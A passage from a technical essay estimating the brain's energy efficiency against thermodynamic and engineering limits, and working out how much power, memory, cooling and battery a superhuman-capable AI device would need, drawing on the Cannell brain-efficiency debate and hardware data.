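- **Reliable bits.** A bit with an energy of kT ln 2 flips at random half the time. An error rate of about 1 percent takes 0.1 electronvolts, and high reliability takes about 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is some 55 times the bound.
- **Analog synapses.** A synapse multiplies with a crowd of charged particles, and the random variation in their number limits its accuracy. Accuracy equivalent to 8 bits takes about 100,000 particles and 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules. For 10^14 to 10^15 events per second, that is 0.1 to 1 watt.
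- **Wires.** Sending a reliable bit through a wire takes about 1 electronvolt per nanometre. At 10 bits per second, the brain's wiring, which his figures imply is about a million kilometres long, would take roughly 1 watt.

Cannell estimates that the synapses and wires together need at least 1.1 to 2 watts. He assumes the brain uses 10 watts, half the usual figure, which is five to nine times that minimum. At 20 watts, it would be 10 to 18 times the minimum.

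Yudkowsky found this hard to believe. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, he wrote that each spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and sends thousands of ions through the cell membrane. The cell then has to pump them all back, and each step is irreversible. Cannell answered that a synapse does more than pass on a bit. It stores a weight, decodes the timing of spikes, multiplies, and adjusts the weight as the brain learns, and adjusting the weight takes more precision than using it. Yudkowsky replied that none of this explained why the job needed 10,000 molecules.

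*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post by a writer called DaemonicSigil, challenges all three parts.

DaemonicSigil argues that a machine can recover most of the energy that keeps a bit stable and has to lose only kT ln 2 when it erases the bit. The slow erasure experiments confirmed that this is physically possible, but conventional chips don't recover that energy, so Cannell's figure is a good one for them. Ho and colleagues' middle value for a reliable switch is 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, or about one electronvolt.

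Synapses multiply with analog signals, but a computer doesn't have to. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure for an analog synapse. Conventional digital chips can't get close to that, however. Ho and colleagues' ceiling on their efficiency, scaled to 8 bits, comes to 9 × 10^-16 joules per operation, about the same as Cannell's figure.

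A weaker point in Cannell's argument is the assumption of 8 bits. He defends it partly by noting that artificial networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn, but the synapse measurements he cites average about 5. Each bit of analog accuracy quadruples the energy, so 5-bit synapses would need about 1/64 as much energy as 8-bit ones. Levy and Calvert estimate that a neuron fires after roughly 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions, and if only their total has to be accurate, each one can be noisier still. Both changes lower the minimum energy and put the brain further above it.

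DaemonicSigil notes that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and a machine can recover the launch energy when it slows the drive down. Cannell accepts that light and superconductors can carry signals with little loss, but considers optical parts too large, and superconductors too impractical, for the short connections that make up most of a brain or chip.

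Cannell's rule fits ordinary wires well at ordinary voltages. At 1 volt, both his rule and the wire capacitance that Ho and colleagues report give about 100 femtojoules per millimetre. At 0.1 volts, his rule gives 10 femtojoules per millimetre, but the capacitance gives only 1, because the energy to charge a wire falls with the square of the voltage. His figure is therefore an engineering estimate, and a low-voltage wire with low-energy error correction could use less energy.

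In the discussion under DaemonicSigil's post, Cannell conceded the main point. He said he had always meant conventional, irreversible machines, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He also dismissed reversible computing as roughly the work of Michael Frank and a few graduate students, though this was before Vaire built its Ice River test chip.

Yudkowsky's figure is sound as a comparison with physical limits. If each synaptic event counts as one 8-bit operation that erases ten bits, the brain uses 1 million to 10 million times the Landauer minimum energy. If each event counts as 100 such operations, the factor is still at least 10,000.

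Whether Cannell is right about conventional machines depends on which estimate of their maximum efficiency is correct. Frank and Edwards put the practical limit at 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule at 8 bits. If each event in the brain counts as one operation, the brain is within a factor of ten of that limit. Ho and colleagues' limit is 34 times higher, which would put the brain 34 to 340 times below it.

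### The brain beside a 2026 chip

The table's figures for the brain cover the whole organ at 20 watts, while those for NVIDIA's Rubin cover the chip and its memory at peak speed.

| Machine | Precision | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, one operation per synaptic event | about 5 bits | 3.5–35 |
| Brain, Carlsmith's central estimate | 8 bits | 50 |
| Brain, Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 8 bits | 0.5–5,000 |
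| Rubin | 8 bits | 7.6–9.7 |
| Rubin | 4 bits | 15–19 |

Using a 2023 survey of chips, Olin-Ammentorp expected a digital multiplication to use as little energy as a synaptic event within about a decade. At 8 bits, the Rubin chip's efficiency is already two to three times his lower figure for the brain, and at 4 bits it is near the middle of his range. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is still five to seven times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits. The uncertainty about what a synapse does is much larger than any of these differences.

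The brain's advantage is clearer when a machine works for one person at a time. A chip that reads each 4-bit weight from memory for a single user gets only about 10^11 operations per joule, however efficient its arithmetic is. The brain gets 35 to 350 times as many, even if each synaptic event counts as only one operation. If a digital machine stored a 4.7-bit weight for each of the brain's synapses and read one from ordinary memory for every synaptic event, the reading alone would take 1.6 to 16 kilowatts at 5 picojoules per bit.

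But AI systems don't have to copy the brain's structure, and they already use less energy for some of the same work. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain uses 6 joules per word, since people speak at about 200 words per minute. He counts the brain's full power because a person can't switch off sight or balance while talking. At two tokens per word, a copy of Mistral Large 4 serving one user would need about 2 joules per word to read its weights from memory. That figure is too low when the model writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and the comparison doesn't account for differences in the quality of the words.

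One commenter on the prize post argued that the dispute matters little for AI in data centres, because even if a server needed a thousand times the brain's power to match a person, its electricity would cost less per hour than the local minimum wage. But that server would draw 20 kilowatts, so a portable version would need about 80 kilograms of lithium-ion batteries for every hour of use.

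## How much computation a gram of matter can do

A portable computer has to carry its processor, memory, cooling and batteries, so its size depends on how much computation each gram can do. Quantum mechanics and relativity set the ultimate limits, but these are so far above what any real machine achieves that storage, heat and battery life determine a device's size instead.

### Energy limits speed

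A quantum system needs energy to change quickly. Its state can combine several energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by Planck's constant, h (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). In an equal combination of energy 0 and energy 2E, the average energy is E and the second part oscillates 2E/h times per second. After half a cycle, which takes h/(4E), a measurement could always distinguish the system's new state from its original one. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that no system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can make such a change in less time.

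A system that flips back and forth between two states can do so at most 6 × 10^33 times per second for each joule it contains. Margolus and Levitin found that the maximum is half as high, about 3 × 10^33, for a long sequence of different states, which is closer to what a computer goes through. The machine holds this energy while it computes and doesn't have to turn it into heat, so their theorem doesn't limit how many operations a chip can do per joule it consumes.

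Today's chips run far below this speed limit. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation uses about 10^-16 joules per logic operation. That much energy would allow 6 × 10^17 flips per second, about 300 million times the clock rate of an NVIDIA H100.

Energy alone may not limit computing speed. Jordan (2017), *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer whose speed relative to its energy grows in proportion to the number of steps in the program. A clock register records which step the machine has reached, and the machine starts in a broad wave spread over many clock positions. As the wave moves along the register, the whole program runs, but the system passes through only about three fully distinct states, however many steps there are. The theorem still holds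 because it limits how fast a system passes through distinct states, not how fast it runs program steps. In Jordan's main version, the clock needs one extra quantum bit per step, so a faster machine also needs more memory. He concludes that a speed limit has to include limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The best-known calculation of what matter could compute is Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, which imagines an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Lloyd assumes that all of its mass is available as energy:

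1. By E = mc², one kilogram is 1 × (3.0 × 10^8)² ≈ 9.0 × 10^16 joules.
2. Each joule allows 4/h ≈ 6.0 × 10^33 flips per second.
3. The product is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

These operations are single logic steps on bits, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes hundreds of them. Using the Margolus–Levitin rate for long sequences would halve the result. The older Bremermann limit is mc²/h, or 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's number. Bremermann derived it from the uncertainty relation between energy and time, but *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, reports that the validity of his derivation is widely disputed. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers Lloyd's maximum by three orders of magnitude for highly parallel computers and nine for serial ones.

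Energy and size also limit how much memory an object can hold. Bekenstein's *How does the entropy/information bound work* explains a bound he proposed in 1981. An object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most 2πkER/ħc, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. He derived the bound by imagining lowering an object into a black hole. If the object held more entropy than this, the black hole would gain less entropy than the object had, and total entropy would fall. E has to include the rest mass. If it counted only energy of motion, making the particles in a box heavier would lower E and therefore the bound, without changing the number of ways to arrange them.

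Dividing the Bekenstein bound by k ln 2 converts it to bits, giving 1.6 × 10^42 bits for a one-kilogram sphere of one litre. Lloyd assumes that his laptop stores its information in ordinary radiation, and calculates that it could use only about 2 × 10^31 bits, tens of billions of times fewer. The bound is therefore of no practical use in sizing a device.

Lloyd's laptop could reach its calculated speed only by using all its mass as energy, which would make it a plasma at about 600 million kelvin. It would also have to radiate away its errors, and Lloyd puts the power required at 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. At that rate, the laptop would use up its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. In a real computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the atoms, and only a tiny fraction takes part in switching.

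Lloyd also works out a less extreme case using ordinary matter. A kilogram contains around 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic operations, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second. The kilogram could then do 10^40 operations per second, or 10^37 per gram.

Even this version would have to be almost perfectly reversible. If each operation erased one bit at the Landauer bound, a gram would release about 3 × 10^16 watts of heat, several thousand times the world's electricity production. A gram that can shed only one watt can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second at room temperature, whatever it is made of. That is about 3 × 10^16 times lower than the quantum limit on its operations per second.

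### Storing a trillion weights

Memory is a much smaller problem. A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 4 × 10^12 bits, or 500 gigabytes. Storing them at one silicon atom per bit would take 0.2 nanograms of silicon.

Laboratories have come close to that density on flat surfaces. Bennewitz's *Atomic Scale Memory at a Silicon Surface* described a memory that stores each bit as the presence or absence of a single silicon atom. Because the atoms need space around them, each bit takes up the area of 20 surface atoms, which gives 250 terabits per square inch (*Probe-based data storage*, 2015). That memory could be written only once. *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory* (2016) reached 502 terabits per square inch with 8,000 bits, each stored as the position of a missing chlorine atom on a copper surface. At that density a trillion weights would cover about 5 square millimetres. *Detecting and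 Directing Single Molecule Binding Events on H-Si(100)* (2019) reached 1.36 bits per square nanometre, which would fit the same weights into about 3 square millimetres, but its array held only 24 bits.

The chlorine memory needs cooling, because its pattern is stable only up to about 77 kelvin. Researchers rewrote the 24-bit array at 4.5 kelvin, which doesn't show whether rewriting would work at room temperature. The surface also needs supporting material beneath it. A copper sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick and 5 square millimetres in area weighs 4.6 milligrams, millions of times more than the atoms that hold the data.

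The larger difficulty is reading the data. A scanning tunnelling microscope reads these memories by moving a fine tip over the surface. Even at a million bits per second, one tip would need 46 days to read a trillion weights once. DNA, which Bennewitz uses for comparison, holds two bits per base pair, so the same data would weigh about 2 nanograms. However, sequencing machines take many hours to read it. In Lloyd's extreme case, a computer reads 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits per second. He puts the time at about 10,000 years, although his own figures give about 3,200.

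A useful measure of a memory is therefore the time needed to read all of it. The masses below are rough estimates for the storage parts alone, treating each memory stack as a solid silicon block about a centimetre square and just under a millimetre high.

| Storage for 500 gigabytes | Approximate mass | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|
| MicroSD card | 0.25 grams | about 40 minutes, at 0.2 gigabytes per second |
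| One stack of high-bandwidth flash | 0.2 grams | 0.2 to 1.3 seconds |
| 21 stacks of HBM3E, the memory on recent AI chips | 4 grams | 0.02 seconds |

The microSD card and the flash stack weigh about the same, but the card would take thousands of times longer to read. A dense network has to read all 500 gigabytes for each token, so it would generate about one token every 40 minutes from the card. Mistral Large 4, which reads only its active weights, would still take about two minutes per token.

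High-bandwidth flash packages permanent-storage chips in stacks, like fast working memory, with many more parallel connections than ordinary flash. StorageReview's *High Bandwidth Flash Gets Its First Open Spec* reports that SK hynix and Sandisk's specification allows up to 512 gigabytes per stack and between 0.4 and 3.0 terabytes per second. Mistral Large 4 needs about 25 gigabytes of weights per token, so one stack could supply enough for 16 to 120 tokens per second, compared with 0.8 to 6 for a dense trillion-weight network. The dense network's 4-bit weights would only just fit in one stack, and the shared scales in NVIDIA's 4-bit format would bring the total to 563 gigabytes, requiring a second.

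Nobody can buy such a stack yet. TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026) reports that Sandisk has sent its first design for manufacture and expects samples in 2027 and mass production in 2028. StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* gives a planned speed of 1.6 terabytes per second and says the remaining steps include stacking the chips and testing how heat affects them. Flash wears out with rewriting, so NAND Research's *HBF Announcement* recommends it for weights and not for the KV cache. A device would therefore also need a few gigabytes of ordinary memory. Tom's Hardware's *SanDisk's new High Bandwidth Flash memory enables 4TB of VRAM on GPUs* says flash will never respond as fast as DRAM, which matters if a network's experts are stored in many small blocks.

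Even without the new flash, 500 gigabytes of today's fastest memory weighs only a few grams, so the memory's mass will not limit how small a device can be. The energy needed to read it might.

### Getting rid of heat

If every cubic centimetre of a device computes at the same rate, its power grows with its volume, but the heat can leave only through its surface. Doubling the length of each side gives eight times the power and four times the surface area, so each square centimetre has to pass twice as much heat.

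The power limit is lowest for a device people hold, because a surface in prolonged contact with skin should stay below roughly 45 °C. In a room at 25 °C, still air and radiation together remove about 10 watts per square metre for each degree the surface is warmer than the room. A surface at 45 °C can therefore shed about 200 watts per square metre, or 0.02 watts per square centimetre. A phone has about 250 square centimetres of surface, so it can run at around 5 watts.

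Inside a machine, much more heat can pass through a small area:

| Surface | Watts per square centimetre | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld device | 0.02 | 20 °C warmer than still air |
| Human brain | 0.035 | 20 watts through a 1.3-litre sphere |
| Air-cooled H100 chip | 43 | 350 watts through 8.1 square centimetres |
| Liquid-cooled Rubin chip | 110–140 | 1,800–2,300 watts, if its two processor dies are each as large as the H100's |
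| Chip with water channels etched into the silicon | several hundred to over 1,000 | Laboratory experiments |

The chip figures are slightly too high because they include the power used by the memory beside the processor. They also apply to the surface of the chip, while the handheld figure applies to the outside of the device. The H100's heat sink spreads 350 watts over a large area of thin metal fins, so each square centimetre of fin passes only a fraction of a watt to the air. Even with a faster way to cool the chip, the outside of the device still has to get rid of the heat.

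Heat has already changed how engineers design processors. Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip in 2004 because its power density required awkward cooling, as Markov recounts. Since then the power of each transistor has fallen more slowly than its size, so a denser chip can't use all its transistors at full speed at once. Engineers call the idle transistors dark silicon. Markov also notes that the number of connections from a chip to the outside grows with its edge or surface, while its capacity grows with its area or volume, so packing a machine more tightly makes both heat and data harder to move.

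### Cannell's shrunken brain

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that evolution could not have made the brain much smaller because it would overheat. He estimates that the brain gives off 10 watts of heat through 0.01 square metres of surface, or 1,000 watts per square metre. An object losing that much heat by radiation alone reaches about 91 °C. Making the brain ten times smaller in each direction, at the same power, cuts its surface a hundredfold. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the temperature rises by the fourth root of 100, or 3.16 times, to roughly 1,180 kelvin. Making it a hundred times smaller in each direction would give 3,750 kelvin. Cannell concludes that the brain is perhaps 10 to 100 times larger than a computer of equal power would have to be, partly because of cooling.

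Cannell's calculation uses too small a surface area for the brain. A sphere of 1.3 litres, about the volume of a brain, has a surface of 0.058 square metres, nearly six times Cannell's figure. If the calculation uses that area, the usual 20 watts and a room at 300 kelvin, the shrunken brain would reach about 890 kelvin.

More importantly, hardly anything that computes cools itself by radiation alone. The shrunken brain would have to shed 3.5 watts per square centimetre, a twelfth of what an air-cooled H100 handles. Half a gram of water per second, warming by 10 °C, would carry away all 20 watts. Blood cools the real brain in much the same way. About 750 millilitres flow through it each minute, leaving less than half a degree warmer and releasing the heat elsewhere in the body. Cannell mentions active cooling, and attributes the size of human brains to people's ability to sweat over their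 whole skin, but his temperature calculations leave out active cooling.

His argument is stronger if it applies to the whole device. To lose 20 watts of heat at a skin-safe temperature without a fan, a device needs 1,000 square centimetres of surface, more than the brain has. Counting both sides, that is a flat sheet about 22 centimetres square, even if the processor inside is the size of a sugar lump. A fan would allow a smaller device, and so would evaporating water, which removes about 2,400 joules per gram. Removing 20 watts this way would use 30 grams of water an hour.

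### What a device weighs

A bare H100 chip weighs about 1.5 grams, given its area of 814 square millimetres and the standard silicon wafer thickness of about 0.78 millimetres. The plug-in card that carries it weighs 1,200 grams according to NVIDIA, and the server maker HPE lists 1.7 kilograms for a card with the same architecture. The rest of a card's mass is memory, circuit board, power supply parts and, above all, heat sink. NVIDIA's figure excludes the server's fans, which the card's passive heat sink needs for airflow (NVIDIA, 2023).

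NVIDIA's data sheet for the board lists a speed of 3.0 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second for sparse calculations, equivalent to 1.5 × 10^15 for dense ones. The phone in the table below weighs a typical 200 grams and peaks at 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly what makers have claimed for recent expensive models. The brain's figure uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second, and the last column again assumes batteries that store 250 watt-hours per kilogram.

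| Machine | Mass (grams) | Power (watts) | Watts per gram | 8-bit operations per second per gram | Running time on a kilogram of battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, bare chip | 1.5 | 350 | 240 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 43 minutes |
| H100, full board | 1,200 | 350 | 0.29 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 43 minutes |
| Phone | 200 | 5 | 0.025 | 2 × 10^11 | 50 hours |
| Brain | 1,400 | 20 | 0.014 | 7 × 10^11 | 12.5 hours |

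The bare chip does about 800 times as much computation per gram as the board, but it would overheat almost at once without the board's other 1,198 grams. The board, the phone and the brain are within a factor of about six of one another, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate for the brain. These masses leave out the fans that cool the board and the heart, lungs and skin that feed and cool the brain.

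The H100 board has 3.4 grams of hardware per watt, and a battery needs 4 grams per watt for each hour of use, so a battery that lasts an hour outweighs the board. To run for a 16-hour day, the board would need 22.4 kilograms of battery. The whole machine would then weigh 23.6 kilograms and do 6.4 × 10^10 operations per second per gram, a twentieth of the figure for the board alone. Even if the chip, board and heat sink weighed nothing, speed per gram would rise by only 5 percent.

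### Why efficiency decides

The last table follows from one relation:

operations per second per gram = operations per joule × watts per gram.

Cooling and batteries both limit the watts per gram. A cube 10 centimetres on each side can shed about 12 watts at a skin-safe temperature. At twice the density of water it weighs 2 kilograms, so it can use 0.006 watts per gram. A 1-centimetre cube can use 0.06 watts per gram because it has more surface for its mass, but only 0.12 watts in total. A battery that has to last 16 hours supplies 0.016 watts per gram of battery, however small the device is. Data centres can raise these numbers with fans, liquid cooling and mains power. A device that someone carries all day can use at most a few hundredths of a watt per gram, so nearly all further progress has to come from doing more operations per joule.

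Packing transistors more tightly therefore helps only if each operation also uses less energy. A phone chip with twice the density but the same energy per operation could do no more work, because the phone would still be limited to 5 watts. Doubling operations per joule doubles the speed at the same power, or lets a device of fixed speed halve its battery and much of its heat sink.

Engineers can also save energy by using more silicon and running it more slowly. The H100 comes in a 700-watt version and a 350-watt board version, and at 16 bits the board reaches 76 percent of the larger version's speed on half the power. That makes it about 1.5 times as efficient, mostly because it runs slower. Since the chip is about a thousandth of the board's mass, replacing it with ten chips running much more slowly would add only about 13 grams of silicon. Energy-recovering circuits also need more silicon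 to make up for slow clocks, so silicon's small share of the mass favours them too. The extra silicon would be far more expensive, but its mass would not be an obstacle.

At the phone's 0.025 watts per gram, a device with Rubin's peak efficiency at 4 bits would do about 4 × 10^11 operations per second per gram. It would do 1.2 × 10^14 at Ho and colleagues' ceiling for conventional chips, and about 8 × 10^17 at Davidson and colleagues' Landauer limit for 8-bit operations. These figures include only the energy used for arithmetic, or for arithmetic with efficiently used memory. A device that reads every 4-bit weight from today's memory for a single user gets about 10^11 operations per joule, which at 0.025 watts per gram is 2.5 × 10^9 operations per second per gram.

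## How compact a superhuman-capable device could be

The claim that a superhuman AI could run on something small enough to carry rests on five premises:

1. A superhuman system can run on some number of operations per second and some amount of memory.
2. Hardware can do that many operations on the power a small device has.
3. The weights can sit close enough to the arithmetic that reading them doesn't use up the savings.
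4. The device can get rid of its heat.
5. Somebody can manufacture it.

Physical limits directly constrain efficiency, data movement and heat, but they barely constrain how much computation a superhuman system needs, which is the least certain of the five factors.

### The computation a superhuman system needs

Mistral Large 4 is a low reference point for the hardware such a device would need. Writing 20 tokens per second with its 49 billion active weights takes about 2 × 10^12 operations per second, and storing all its weights at 4 bits takes 500 gigabytes. Nobody has shown that a system of this size can outperform the best humans at most intellectual work, and newer systems also fall short of that. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a late-2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although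 Fable and Astra lead its index of general capability.

The figure of 2 × 10^12 operations per second also depends on how much the model writes. If it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, the user waits 42 minutes at 20 tokens per second. Getting the same answer in one minute would take about 8 × 10^13 operations per second.

Estimates based on the brain are higher and much less precise. Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second would be enough to match a human brain, given software that nobody has written. His central estimate is 10^15, while Sharma uses 10^16. These figures leave out memory. At about 5 bits per synapse, storing the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take roughly 60 to 600 terabytes, at least a hundred times what Mistral Large 4 needs.

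Matching one brain also wouldn't make a system superhuman, because no single person is among the best at most kinds of intellectual work. But much of the brain handles sight, movement and the body, and a machine built for intellectual work could leave some of that out.

### Watts for the arithmetic

Dividing operations per second by operations per joule gives the power in watts. The first row of the table uses Sharma's estimate of what data-centre hardware achieves on real work, including memory, networking and cooling. The other rows cover only arithmetic, or a chip running at its peak.

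| Efficiency (operations per joule) | 10^13 per second | 10^15 per second | 10^17 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, sustained (10^12) | 10 W | 1 kW | 100 kW |
| Today, 4-bit peak (about 10^13) | 1 W | 100 W | 10 kW |
| Frank and Edwards's practical limit, 8 bits (3.5 × 10^13) | 0.3 W | 29 W | 2.9 kW |
| Conventional ceiling of Ho and colleagues, 4 bits (4.7 × 10^15) | 2 mW | 0.2 W | 21 W |
| Landauer figure of Davidson and colleagues, 8 bits (3 × 10^19) | 0.3 µW | 30 µW | 3 mW |

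A phone can run at around 5 watts. At today's 4-bit peak, that supports 5 × 10^13 operations per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. At the conventional ceiling, it would support 2.3 × 10^16, or 23 times his central estimate.

How small the device could be therefore depends heavily on which ceiling is right. Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that progress will stop before it reaches their figure. If Frank and Edwards are right, 10^15 operations per second will always take at least about 29 watts on conventional chips, which is manageable for a laptop with a fan but too much for a phone. No one knows how to build the machine in the Landauer row, although reversible logic could in principle use even less power.

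A device might also be superhuman because it thinks faster, but its power use rises in proportion to its speed. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell calculates that an artificial brain using 10 watts at the brain's own speed of about a thousand steps per second would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. He estimates that the brain has to be slow to have a very large memory while using little energy.

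### Bringing the weights to the arithmetic

Generating 20 tokens per second for one user with Mistral Large 4 would take about 20 watts to read the weights from today's memory and only 0.2 watts for the arithmetic.

A brain-sized network makes the problem worse. Cannell calculates that moving 10^15 bits across the 3 centimetres between a graphics processor and its memory takes almost 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. That is pessimistic, because a real brain uses each synapse less than once a second on average. At realistic firing rates, reading 10^14 synapses takes about 1.6 kilowatts.

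Most of this energy goes into wires, so the remedy is to shorten them. Suppose the memory were a millimetre from the arithmetic:

1. A wire on today's chips uses about 0.24 picojoules per bit for each centimetre, so a millimetre takes 0.024.
2. Storing a bit in DRAM takes about 0.01 picojoules, and the chip has to restore each bit after reading it.
3. The total is 0.034 picojoules per bit, about 150 times less than the 5 picojoules that today's memory takes.

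Reading the weights of Mistral Large 4 would then take 0.13 watts at 20 tokens per second, and reading the brain-sized network would take 11 watts. A real memory would use more, because these figures leave out the power used by its long internal wires and by the circuits that detect the stored charge.

The distance is plausible because the 21 stacks of fast memory that could hold Mistral Large 4 are each less than a millimetre high, and a designer could put some arithmetic circuits under every stack.

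But DRAM cells leak charge, and chips have to rewrite every cell about 16 times a second. At 0.01 picojoules per bit, refreshing 500 gigabytes would take about 0.6 watts, several times as much as reading the active weights. For 60 terabytes it would take about 75 watts. A very small device therefore needs a memory that keeps its contents without power, as flash does, but takes as little energy to read as DRAM.

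Lower voltages could reduce the wire energy further, unless Cannell is right that a wire has to lose at least 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes how one winner of the contest over his claims tested this minimum on a 100-metre coaxial cable. The cable can carry up to 160 billion bits per second and delivers 94 milliwatts for every watt of signal put in. At that rate it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum.

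Such a cable is centimetres thick and useless on a chip, but it shows that the minimum isn't a law of nature. Another winner, Steven Byrnes, objected to Cannell's model of a wire as a row of tiny tiles that copy a bit from one to the next. In a short wire the voltage rises everywhere at once, so there is no chain of copies for the Landauer bound to apply to. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's perspective, was much more sceptical of it after the debate.

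### Heat, batteries and mass

The next table combines these figures for Mistral Large 4 at 20 tokens per second and for a network with 10^14 synapses that performs 10^15 operations per second. "Near memory" means the hypothetical memory a millimetre away that needs no refreshing. The surface column uses the limit of 0.02 watts per square centimetre for a fanless device that stays cool enough to hold. The batteries store 250 watt-hours per kilogram and run the device non-stop for 16 hours.

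| Device | Arithmetic | Reading weights | Surface needed | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, today's chip and memory | 0.2 W | 20 W | 1,000 cm² | 1.3 kg |
| Mistral Large 4, today's chip, near memory | 0.2 W | 0.13 W | 17 cm² | 21 g |
| Mistral Large 4, conventional ceiling, near memory | 0.4 mW | 0.13 W | 7 cm² | 9 g |
| Brain-sized network, today's chip and memory | 100 W | 1,600 W | 85,000 cm² | 110 kg |
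| Brain-sized network, conventional ceiling, near memory | 0.2 W | 11 W | 570 cm² | 730 g |

The first device would be about as big as a laptop. The second could be about the size of a matchbox, because bringing the memory closer cuts the power about sixtyfold. Raising the arithmetic's efficiency to the conventional ceiling would then cut the power, surface and battery by another factor of about 2.5. For a device that serves one person, bringing the memory closer matters much more than making the arithmetic more efficient, at least until the two use similar amounts of energy.

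The hardware for the brain-sized network could shrink from a machine too big to carry to something like a tablet. Its storage would weigh about 500 grams at the density of today's fast memory, or about 25 grams at the density planned for high-bandwidth flash.

All these totals are probably too low because they leave out the energy lost in power conversion and used by idle circuits. They are also based on the chip's peak efficiency, which a chip with one user rarely reaches.

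### Building it

Manufacturers could probably make the laptop-sized version with existing processes, although it would need a chip designed for a single user. Whether the matchbox version is feasible depends on the memory. High-bandwidth flash, due in 2028, is the closest product in development, but it is meant to sit beside a processor, so its bits would still travel several millimetres or more.

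Reaching the conventional ceiling would take much longer, from about 17 years at Epoch AI's trend of 40 percent a year to as long as 60 years at the pace of recent manufacturing steps.

Data-centre customers have had little reason to pay for the slow, wide chips that use the least energy. Ho and colleagues calculated that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so halving the power by using twice as much silicon would have cost far more than it saved. Makers of portable devices have a stronger incentive to use them, because their customers have to carry the battery.

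Few companies can make such hardware. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses, according to *Summary* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck.

### How much better software could get

Software could change the size of the device more than any of this hardware. In February 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-6, Davidson and colleagues estimated that better software could multiply the useful work from each training operation by about 10^13. The estimate has three steps:

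1. A person learns over a lifetime with about 10^24 operations, which is what 10^15 operations per second comes to over 30 years.
2. If GPT-6 took 10^29 operations to train, and each was as useful as an operation in the brain, training would be 10^5 times less efficient than a human childhood and education.
3. The brain isn't the limit either. People spend little of their time on focused study, better data could teach them more, and evolution designed the brain by blind search under biological constraints. These factors add another 4 to 12 powers of ten.

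The total is 9 to 17 powers of ten, with a midpoint of 13. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough note and say they are less confident in it than usual. Most of the range comes from the last step, which relies on an estimate Davidson had not yet published.

The estimate is also about training, whereas the size of a device depends on the operations needed to run the finished system. A more efficient training method can produce a better network of the same size, which makes the device more capable but no smaller. If all 13 powers of ten applied to running the system, matching a brain would take 100 operations per second. ENIAC, a computer from 1945, could do about 5,000 additions per second, so it is very hard to believe that the whole gain carries over. But even a hundredfold reduction in operations would cut the power for the arithmetic in Carlsmith's central estimate from 100 watts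 to 1 watt on today's chips, the equivalent of about 14 years of hardware progress at 40 percent a year.

Cannell expects much less. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he wrote that the brain is reasonably efficient in software as well as hardware, which leaves some but limited room for improvement. One participant said Cannell was arguing against the idea that an AI could rewrite itself to be just as smart on the equivalent of a 1998 PC. Cannell admits that his software argument is softer and less quantitative than his hardware argument, and he supports it partly by pointing to his early prediction that larger neural networks would keep getting better.

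A critic in the same discussion replied that Cannell has good evidence only for vision, where the brain reaches an answer in close to the fewest possible steps. He has no comparable argument about reasoning, which is a serious gap because a superhuman-capable device would be used mostly for reasoning. But the brain's efficiency at vision makes a gain of 13 powers of ten look less likely, at least for abilities that evolution had a long time to refine.

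The historical record supports steady improvement in training efficiency but doesn't show where it will end. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability have fallen threefold each year. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued. At that rate, a reduction of 13 powers of ten would take about 27 years. Progress is sometimes much faster than this average. By the same estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the average rate.

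### From the frontier to a home computer

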